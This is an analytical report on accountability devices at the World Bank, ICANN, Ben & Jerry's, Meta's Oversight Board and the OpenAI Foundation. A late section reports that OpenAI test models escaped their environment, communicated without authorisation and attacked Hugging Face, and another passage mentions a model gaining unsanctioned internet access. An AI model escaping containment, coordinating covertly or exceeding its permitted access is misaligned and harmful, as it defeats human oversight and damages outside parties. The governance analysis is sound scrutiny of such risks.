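The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people affected by the bank's projects, is the clearest example. After a scandal over a dam on India's Narmada river, campaigners persuaded the United States, Japan and Western European governments to threaten the bank's funding. The bank then accepted the panel despite stiff opposition from senior managers. The IMF, which fewer campaigners follow, has no complaints procedure.

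Private bodies have no member governments for campaigners to lobby. ICANN is again a partial exception, because it accepted its strongest accountability devices in 2016, when it needed the US government's approval to end American supervision.

Lall (2023), in *How effective and accountable are international development organizations?*, reports that institutions that donors rate highly also tend to have stronger accountability mechanisms. But that does not establish that the mechanisms improve performance. In a book chapter, Lall (2023) argues that the conditions that protect an institution from political interference also make it more likely to adopt such mechanisms. Those conditions could produce both the good ratings and the mechanisms.

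### Measuring deterrence

Deterrence rarely leaves a record, so Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, looked beyond the projects that people had complained about. They gathered success ratings for 20,686 aid projects that 12 donor agencies financed between 1956 and 2016. By 2016 all 12 had adopted policies that let people request documents, and nine also let a refused requester appeal to an independent body. The researchers compared the change in ratings when a donor adopted each kind of policy with the change at donors that had not adopted it by then.

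A right to request documents made almost no difference to project ratings on average, adding 0.02 points on a six-point scale. Where the policy included an independent appeal, ratings were 0.29 points higher, enough to move a project in the middle of the range up almost ten percentiles. The World Bank ruled on only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, ten of them before the project had finished, so the appeals themselves cannot have improved many projects.

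More probably, staff took greater care in case somebody asked for records. After an appeal in a country, the World Bank tended to spend a larger share of later project budgets there on preparation and supervision, and those projects scored better, even when the appeal had failed. In Turkey, an activist lost two appeals for records of a disaster-recovery project. A bank employee involved in the case told the researchers that staff were "all frightened" and felt they had to deal with any request.

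The evidence is weaker than the number of projects suggests. Only nine donors had an independent appeal, and two of them had it under the same German law, so the result rests on a handful of rule changes. Donor staff produced some of the ratings, but the result held when the researchers used an independent measure for World Bank projects. The benefit was close to zero in countries with strong courts and little corruption. Even so, this is good evidence that a rarely used procedure can change behaviour if someone independent hears the complaint.

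The equivalent change at ICANN would be more careful contract decisions after the Namecheap ruling. Nobody has measured whether that happened, and it would be hard to measure because one board makes only a few large decisions a year.

### Why the cases mislead

Without such a comparison for private bodies, the evidence comes from disputes that became public, which are not typical. Ten wins in 15 rulings are a poor guide to how often ICANN breaks its rules, because complaints that end in private talks or cost too much to bring never reach a panel.

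Nearly all claimants had money at stake. In 19 of the 22 proceedings on ICANNWiki's list, the claimant had applied for a domain ending. The other three claimants were Namecheap; an owner of adult-site brands, which objected to .xxx; and the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab governments, which objected to .persiangulf. No ordinary internet user filed, so we cannot tell from these cases how the process would treat one.

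Insiders may also have changed course for other reasons. IETF leaders were already revising their guidance on meetings when two engineers appealed, and a collapsing market may have kept advertising off Wikipedia even without the Spanish fork. The claim that a device caused the change is safest where insiders had publicly committed themselves to the opposite course, as the Wikimedia Foundation had over Fram, or where one of them cited the pressure, as an ICANN director did in 2024. Even then, a board may prefer blaming a likely defeat to admitting that its proposal was a bad idea.

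### Interest, clear rules and an outside enforcer

The cases suggest that a device tends to work when its user has a concentrated interest, the text is specific, and someone outside can enforce the result, though there are counterexamples to each condition.

A concentrated interest predicts who will start a case much better than who will win it. Afilias had far more at stake than most claimants, and ICANN's board still gave it the same answer twice. The nonprofits that opposed the .org sale each had fairly little to lose, and the two groups that won access to EU toy-safety standards had no commercial stake, but all of them were organised. Similarly, Honig and colleagues found that appeals helped most in countries with a free press and active civic groups. The At-Large committee, which speaks for individual internet users, had neither money at stake nor allies, and both of its petitions failed.

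Specific text helps most when the judge can do little except interpret the rules. Elz could point to a requirement that the IPv6 draft did not meet. But the At-Large committee could also point to a five-year deadline that ICANN had plainly missed, and the accounting board's duty to consult was clear when the trustees waived it. California's attorney general relied on ICANN's broad commitment to the public interest, though the precise clause requiring ICANN's consent to the sale gave him something to act on.

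Outside enforcement is the strongest of the three, but outside review doesn't always provide it. Afilias and Namecheap both had outside panels, and Namecheap also had a court, yet none of these could order ICANN to change its decision. In its second case, Namecheap (2024) argued that ICANN had failed to remedy the breaches the first panel found. ICANN (2024) replied that it had considered the ruling carefully and that the panel had no authority to grant the remedy Namecheap wanted. Wikipedia's administrators had no legal authority over the foundation but still got Fram's ban reviewed.

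So the better question is whether anyone can impose serious consequences on insiders who keep their decision. Where nobody can, insiders may still give way if doing so causes them little trouble. For example, ICM had no rival for .xxx who would have sued if ICANN gave way, and the IETF could publish the IPv6 draft with a lower status.

That version fits the cases better partly because it was drawn from them, so it should be tested on a dispute whose result is still unknown, such as one now under way at ICANN. Verisign plans to end personal addresses of the form first.last.name and cancel about 22,000 registrations, and ICANN approved the plan in May 2026. In September Patrik Fältström, who chaired ICANN's security committee from 2011 to 2017 and has held a name of this kind since 2001, filed a reconsideration request, according to Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die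 Registry aufhört*. He argues that whoever next registers a family name could recreate the old addresses and receive mail meant for their previous owners.

ICANN had checked the plan for security and found no significant problem, so Fältström's objection is specific and concerns something ICANN says it examined. But he has little money at stake, and nobody outside ICANN can easily penalize the board for refusing him. He will probably lose if the outcome depends on the consequences insiders face, but he has a chance if a precise argument can be enough before an internal judge, as it was for Elz. The board's 135 days to decide run out in mid-January 2027.

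## How have independent overseers inside companies fared?

Ben & Jerry's and Meta have both given outsiders formal power over some of their decisions, and in both cases the outsiders lost the disputes that mattered most to the company. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an independent board that could overrule its owner on social questions, but by January 2026 the board had no independent directors left. Meta's Oversight Board can order Facebook to restore or remove a post, and Meta complies, but Meta rewrote its content rules in January 2025 without consulting the board. Both boards are versions of a mission overseer, a nonprofit, trust or special board whose job is to hold a company to its stated purpose even when its owners would prefer otherwise.

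### What Unilever promised in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on subjects from Cold War spending to growth hormones in milk. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. Unilever won the founders over with terms that Fried and Reiter believe no company had tried before (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026).

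Ben & Jerry's kept its own eleven-seat board. Unilever filled two of the seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and nobody could remove one unless a majority of them asked. The board had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand. It also directed the company's charitable giving, including its payments to the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

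Unilever kept control of everything else, including finances and operations. Every employee reported to its chief executive, so the board could forbid things but had no staff to carry anything out. The arrangement had no end date. Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer later said of the board that "it isn't like Unilever can run out the clock". The former directors and the foundation quote him in a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

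For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In the best example of the board's influence, Unilever dropped a 2008 plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected. That would count as deterrence on the five-outcome scale, but only the board has given this account.

### The fight over sales in the West Bank

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. A year later the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had included the promise to stay against the board's wishes, and the directors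 had to contradict it through NBC News. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring ownership of the business in Israel and the West Bank to him, including the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. He had previously depended on a licence that the board could refuse to renew.

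The directors went to court in July 2022 to stop the transfer. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage, but a judge refused an injunction in August because the directors had not shown such damage. The two sides settled in December, and the transfer remained in place. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almond farmers. This counts as exposure, because the decision cost Unilever money but Unilever did not have to change it.

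### How the board lost its independent directors

The settlement led to further disputes. Unilever rejected the first two groups that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and, in later versions of the complaint, about President Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone. In June 2025 it stopped funding the foundation, saying that the trustees were resisting its auditors. The foundation had been receiving about $5 million a year. Greenfield left the company in protest that September.

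Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. As it took over, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Six of the eight directors had gone by late January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who stayed had links to Magnum or Unilever.

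The former directors challenged the changes in their existing lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on its board. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules for directors and claim the missed settlement payments in their own names. The judge acknowledged that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

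Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*, that the company had added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, so they may be as outspoken as the old board. But unlike the old directors, who appointed one another, they were appointed by the company they are supposed to check.

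The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless a court rules in its favour, according to FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations*. Magnum told Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. Mittal is suing Unilever for defamation, and Magnum accuses her of fostering a toxic culture on the board. No court has ruled on either allegation.

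### Can overseers do too much?

Most critics of mission overseers expect them to be too weak, giving way to investors who supply the money and employees who want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that concludes a drift towards profit may be inevitable. They accept that this can happen but argue that the opposite failure is just as real.

Fried and Reiter call the people in these posts "mission guardians". A goal such as benefiting society is too open-ended for anyone to write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it, and at Ben & Jerry's nobody outside the board could replace them either. Such guardians can therefore make a very expensive mistake before anyone can stop them. Fried and Reiter call the worst case "double trouble", in which guardians harm the investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. In their view, this happened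 at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors' attempt to end sales in the West Bank left Zinger with a permanent right to sell there.

Their remedy is an override, or "kill switch", that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Anthropic has one. Guardians who know investors can remove them will hold back before they provoke a crisis, and if they don't, the investors can end the crisis by dismissing them. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians without an override again. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do much for the public, since rivals without guardians would take up any profitable work those companies gave up.

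The paper's evidence comes from only three companies. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, whose board failed to remove its chief executive in 2023, had no override, and Anthropic's override has never been used. The paper leaves out Novo Nordisk and Hershey, which also have outside investors and a controlling foundation or trust, because their missions rarely conflict with profit. That is a fair way to define the subject, but it limits the evidence to companies where a serious clash was likely. Even at Ben & Jerry's, the arrangement lasted twenty years before it broke down. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes.

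The harm to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value around the time of the announcement, but they also note that it had just published disappointing results. The headline of the article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, a Fortune report on the paper, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but by then Unilever had many other problems. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz on the board. The spin-off may have been partly an escape from the dispute, as Fried and Reiter suggest, but it would have been a drastic way to get rid of one brand, because Unilever disposed of a whole division that included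 Magnum, Wall's and Breyers. The clearest damage is the states' sales of shares and bonds, which Gioino puts at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of what Unilever was worth.

The harm to the mission is also less clear than "the opposite of what they wanted" implies. If the directors had done nothing, Zinger would have gone on selling in the settlements under his licence, as he had for more than thirty years. Their campaign lost them the chance to stop him later, but it won some money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter think the directors were not pursuing the company's mission, because the documents from 2000 list priorities such as sustainability and call the mission "nonpartisan". But the company had taken sides on the Gulf War before Unilever bought it, and both founders publicly supported the 2021 decision. The better evidence for double trouble came later, when the directors lost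 their seats and the foundation lost its income.

That later evidence also supports a different explanation, that the board failed because it could not enforce its rights. The former directors argued in their June brief that if they could not sue, their powers would depend on Unilever policing itself. The merger agreement gave the right to an injunction to Ben & Jerry's, whose chief executive Unilever appointed. Two months after the brief, Castel read the agreement as the directors had feared. His ruling also weakens Fried and Reiter's description of the board, published in May, as "fully insulated" from investors. Their footnote on Magnum's bylaw changes said that the changes were under challenge and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. This is true, but Unilever may not have tried hard enough to remove them before then.

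A right to sue might not have protected the board either. In 2022 the directors got a hearing, but the judge refused them an injunction because they had not proved harm. They would probably have needed a clause that cancelled any licence or transfer made without their consent, so that Zinger's lawyers would have refused to sign.

An override would have helped Unilever but not the mission. With one, Unilever, as the only shareholder, could have dismissed the directors in July 2021 and renewed Zinger's licence. Fried told Gioino that guardians facing an override "can't go too far", and the paper concedes that it makes them more likely to do too little. The override therefore makes overseers acceptable to investors by confining them to disputes that investors can tolerate losing. Companies may need some protection of that kind to raise money at all, but a company that adopts it should not expect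 its overseers to win when the mission becomes very expensive.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has much narrower powers, and it has lasted. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed an independent body for content disputes in 2018, and the board began taking cases in October 2020. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. The board now proposes its own new members.

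Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it contributed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees manage the money and formally appoint the members. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions in cases. Meta cannot take the money back, but no one else contributes, so the board will eventually need more from Meta.

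Users who have lost an appeal within Meta can ask the Oversight Board to review the company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can also refer cases, and the board chooses which to hear. The board's decisions on posts are binding, and Meta must carry them out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

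In 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta left it up as newsworthy. Meta's Oversight Board overruled that decision and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta took the video down but declined to suspend him.

The most famous case before Facebook's Oversight Board was the suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension, but it objected that the company's rules gave no basis for making it indefinite and gave Facebook six months to reconsider. Facebook set the suspension at two years and let him back in early 2023.

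In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board received about 1.3 million appeals and published twelve decisions on cases, so its rulings on posts can matter only as examples. Its advice to Meta affects more people. That year it examined "cross-check", a programme that gave celebrities and politicians extra protection from Meta's moderators, and Meta accepted 26 of its 32 recommendations in whole or in part. By December 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and it counted about three-quarters as carried out, including those that Meta had adopted partly or was still working on. This is a respectable record for advice, but the count includes clearer notices to users and changes in what Meta allows equally.

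On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board had no part in the decision. In April it criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, but Meta kept them. In September 2026 Meta was preparing to test the user notes in 16 Latin American countries. The board saw some benefits for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, according to *Meta* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.de.

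The board is still active. It overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician, finding that the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). In June 2026 it questioned whether Meta gives people a fair process before banning their accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October its co-chairs criticised Meta's handling of content connected with Brazil's elections and with "No Kings", the American protest movement against Trump, which Meta blamed on technical glitches (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

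### The two boards on the same scale

| Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's: factory closure, 2008 | Deterrence, by the board's own account |
| Ben & Jerry's: transfer of the Israeli business, 2022 | Exposure |
| Ben & Jerry's: rejected charities, 2024 | No effect |
| Ben & Jerry's: removal of the independent directors, 2025–26 | No effect so far |
| Meta: single posts | Reversal |
| Meta: Trump's suspension, 2021 | Reopening |
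| Meta: cross-check, 2022 | Reversal in part |
| Meta: new content rules, 2025 | Exposure |

Meta's Oversight Board has a better record than Ben & Jerry's independent directors, largely because it asks for less. Meta gives up almost nothing by restoring one post, and following the board's advice on cross-check helped it respond to an embarrassing press investigation. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop the company's sales in an entire market. When the Oversight Board objected to something Zuckerberg cared about, it had no more success than those directors.

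Meta cannot impose a retroactive term limit on Oversight Board members the way Magnum did on Ben & Jerry's directors, because the board's charter can change only if Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members all agree. But the charter does not oblige Meta to put more money into the trust.

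## Who can make the OpenAI Foundation do its job?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only outsiders with a clear right to sue the OpenAI Foundation if it neglects its mission. The Foundation is the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. It has more formal power than the overseers at Ben & Jerry's or Meta ever had. But most of its directors also sit on the board they supervise, and when an earlier board dismissed the chief executive, it had to take him back within days.

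### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, which the nonprofit's board also controlled. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. Former directors testified at a trial in 2026 that he had misled them.

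The board needed nobody's consent to dismiss Sam Altman. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and the board reinstated him. Gioino reports that the directors most concerned with safety then lost their seats, and that prominent safety researchers eventually left to start rival companies. On the five-outcome scale, the dismissal had no effect, and it left the overseers weaker.

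The threat worked for the same reasons as the browser makers' break with W3C. The employees had the knowledge that made the company valuable, and Microsoft would hire them all. But unlike Wikipedia's administrators, who stopped work to restrain the people in charge, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave to protect their chief executive from the board that supervised him. A court could have confirmed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but it could not have ordered the engineers to stay. To keep him out, the board would have needed the support of a large investor or a good part of the staff, and it seems to have had neither.

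### What the Foundation controls

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the reorganisation closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

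The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create new kinds of shares that vote on directors.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics who had urged the states to block the deal. If every ordinary share carries one vote, these shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their own votes to remove a director without the Foundation's support at closing, and they would need a smaller share if new share issues shrink its stake. The Foundation would still choose the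 replacements.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, as it considered a stock market listing in 2027 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). A second director who serves only the Foundation joined in September. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves to replace that whole board.

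The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is meant to be the exception. It can require safety measures or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company. The rule doesn't cover the committee's other members, and all of the Foundation's current directors except Kolter and the one who joined in September also sit on the company's board.

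### What the two states can enforce

California and Delaware both supervise charities and could have challenged the reorganisation on that basis. Each agreed not to object in return for about twenty commitments, and the two sets are largely the same. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's in 28 clauses. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's Statement of No Objection, issued a day after the memorandum.

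The memorandum has only two parties, California's attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that became the Foundation. Users, employees and rivals cannot enforce it. The commercial company is not a party in its own name, so the state would normally have to act through the Foundation. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit, a small sign of how little separated the two organizations. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

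The most important commitment is that, on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The state can easily check that this rule exists, because it is in the company's charter. Proving that directors broke it would be very hard, because the rule concerns their motives, and a director who wants to beat a competitor can always argue that humanity benefits from having the model sooner.

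The mission's wording makes this harder. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) in February that it would now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote about the Ben & Jerry's case, thinks the change matters little because the committee keeps its veto. The veto does matter more than the wording, but the committee must also decide by the mission, and a judge reviewing its decision would find nothing about safety there. The company has adopted the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that covers long-term safety, but Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter would have to be part of the company's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally.

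The committee's veto rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI must show the contract to California's attorney general but need not publish it. The committee's detailed powers are in a September 2024 board document, which is also unpublished, and the Foundation must warn the attorney general before materially changing those powers. Kolter can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, including any additional safety information. But he won't learn through these rights about a problem that management hasn't told the directors about.

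The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a cut in its own Class N rights or a move out of California. Delaware requires the same notice except for a move. In California, a notice that leaves out material facts does not count, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general would therefore learn of a deal in time to object, a position that helped stop the sale of .org, but would have no veto and would have to go to court. The memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares altogether. The notice list does not name that step, although it would probably count as a change of control.

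The table separates what a state could prove from what depends on the people involved.

| Commitment | Breach a state could prove | What rests on good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only safety decisions | The charter no longer contains the rule | What directors had in mind when they voted |
| Safety committee's approval right | The contract is missing, or its terms changed without word to the state | Whether the committee ever refuses |
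| Two directors who serve only the Foundation | The board lists | Whether they challenge the other nine |
| 21 days' notice | A listed change went ahead without it | Whether the Foundation turns down a bad deal |
| Meetings with the state: twice a year for Foundation directors, quarterly for executives | Nobody was available | How frank they are |
| Annual public report on the mission | No report appeared | How much it discloses |
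| Majority of independent directors | An employee or manager tipped the balance | The company's board decides who else counts as independent |

Another clause gives the Foundation more power than it seems to use. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own investigators if the Foundation's directors asked for them.

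The states had the most power before the deal closed, when they could refuse it. Their promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given them accurate and complete information, so in theory they could reopen the matter. But a judge would be reluctant to unwind a share structure that investors had already bought into, especially after a stock market listing.

### Is the Foundation's control real?

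The attorneys general deterred OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control of its commercial company. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to let the company run itself and to turn the nonprofit into a separate charity for causes such as health and education. In May 2025, after both states intervened, it said that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that talks with the two states had changed the plan. This is the biggest change that any outside authority has yet obtained from OpenAI.

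Delaware hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis for its review, which took more than a year. A spokesperson for Attorney General Kathy Jennings said that the state does not often intervene at this level and usually does so over nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the result as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry".

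Critics reply that the Foundation's control is a formality. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had plainly functioned as a for-profit since November 2023. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Fried says Altman picked them, although Adam D'Angelo, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, is still a director.

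Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites research by two watchdog groups, which found that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. The two bankers who joined in July run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. These ties do not break the memorandum, because the company's board decides which relationships matter.

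The Foundation's finances may also encourage it to favour speed. Before 2025 OpenAI capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The Foundation gave that up for its 26% stake and a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could sway decisions about releases. Foundation directors might not feel a conflict, because they could tell themselves that a higher share price serves the mission by paying for more grants.

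California also had economic interests at stake. The memorandum's first clause keeps both headquarters in the state, and its preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the deal fell through, though Altman said he had told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would not threaten to leave. An attorney general who answers to California's voters has good reason to keep OpenAI in the state, which could discourage a lawsuit.

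I think the critics are right about ordinary business, where the Foundation can do little except appoint and dismiss directors, but less convincing on safety. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign against the deal, called the committee's powers and the mission-only rule the deal's two "silver linings". Whether those powers are more than a formality depends on how the committee has used them.

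### What the trial revealed

The best evidence comes from a failed lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He accused OpenAI of betraying its original mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the reorganisation but offered an early trial, and on 18 May 2026 the jury ruled against Musk. The verdict did not change the two states' powers. It also does not show that the Foundation now supervises the company well, because Musk's complaint was about how OpenAI became a business.

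Six days before the verdict, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of OpenAI's compliance published in September, welcomes this but notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted. The delays may predate the 2025 agreements. They count as reopening on the five-outcome scale, because the company had to decide again, and they partly answer Weissman.

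Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds. But Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, and as of September the Foundation had no chief executive. Musk gained nothing from the case except the public disclosure of information, which was useful to others.

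### The incident at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. On 27 June its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

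Not For Private Gain lists the mission-only rule as one that OpenAI may have broken. A breach would be difficult to prove, because the rule governs what directors consider, and engineers seem to have made most of these choices. Bad judgement about a test also does not prove that anyone put money first.

The incident exposes a gap in the committee's best-known power, which is to halt a release, because these models did their damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and its contract gives it a say over the company's safety decisions, so it may have had the authority to stop the tests. Nobody outside knows whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

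### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed down three times in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its development work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In late September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

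It is unclear what part the committee played in this. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause at the Critical level, and CBS News describes the shelving as OpenAI's choice. These reports suggest that management made the decision, but they do not rule out the committee's influence. Executives who expect the committee to refuse a model may withdraw it first, and outsiders could not distinguish that from a decision the executives reached alone.

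The committee has the final say on releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, it must at least have allowed Astra's release at the beginning of September. Kolter had not commented publicly on the safety incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

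It would be hard to find a standard for judging that decision. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework, last updated in April 2025, contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level because OpenAI had meant to write them before any model got there. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the EU. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower document, but the broader promise to stop development at the Critical level remains voluntary.

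### The second separate director

The agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who serves only the Foundation. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

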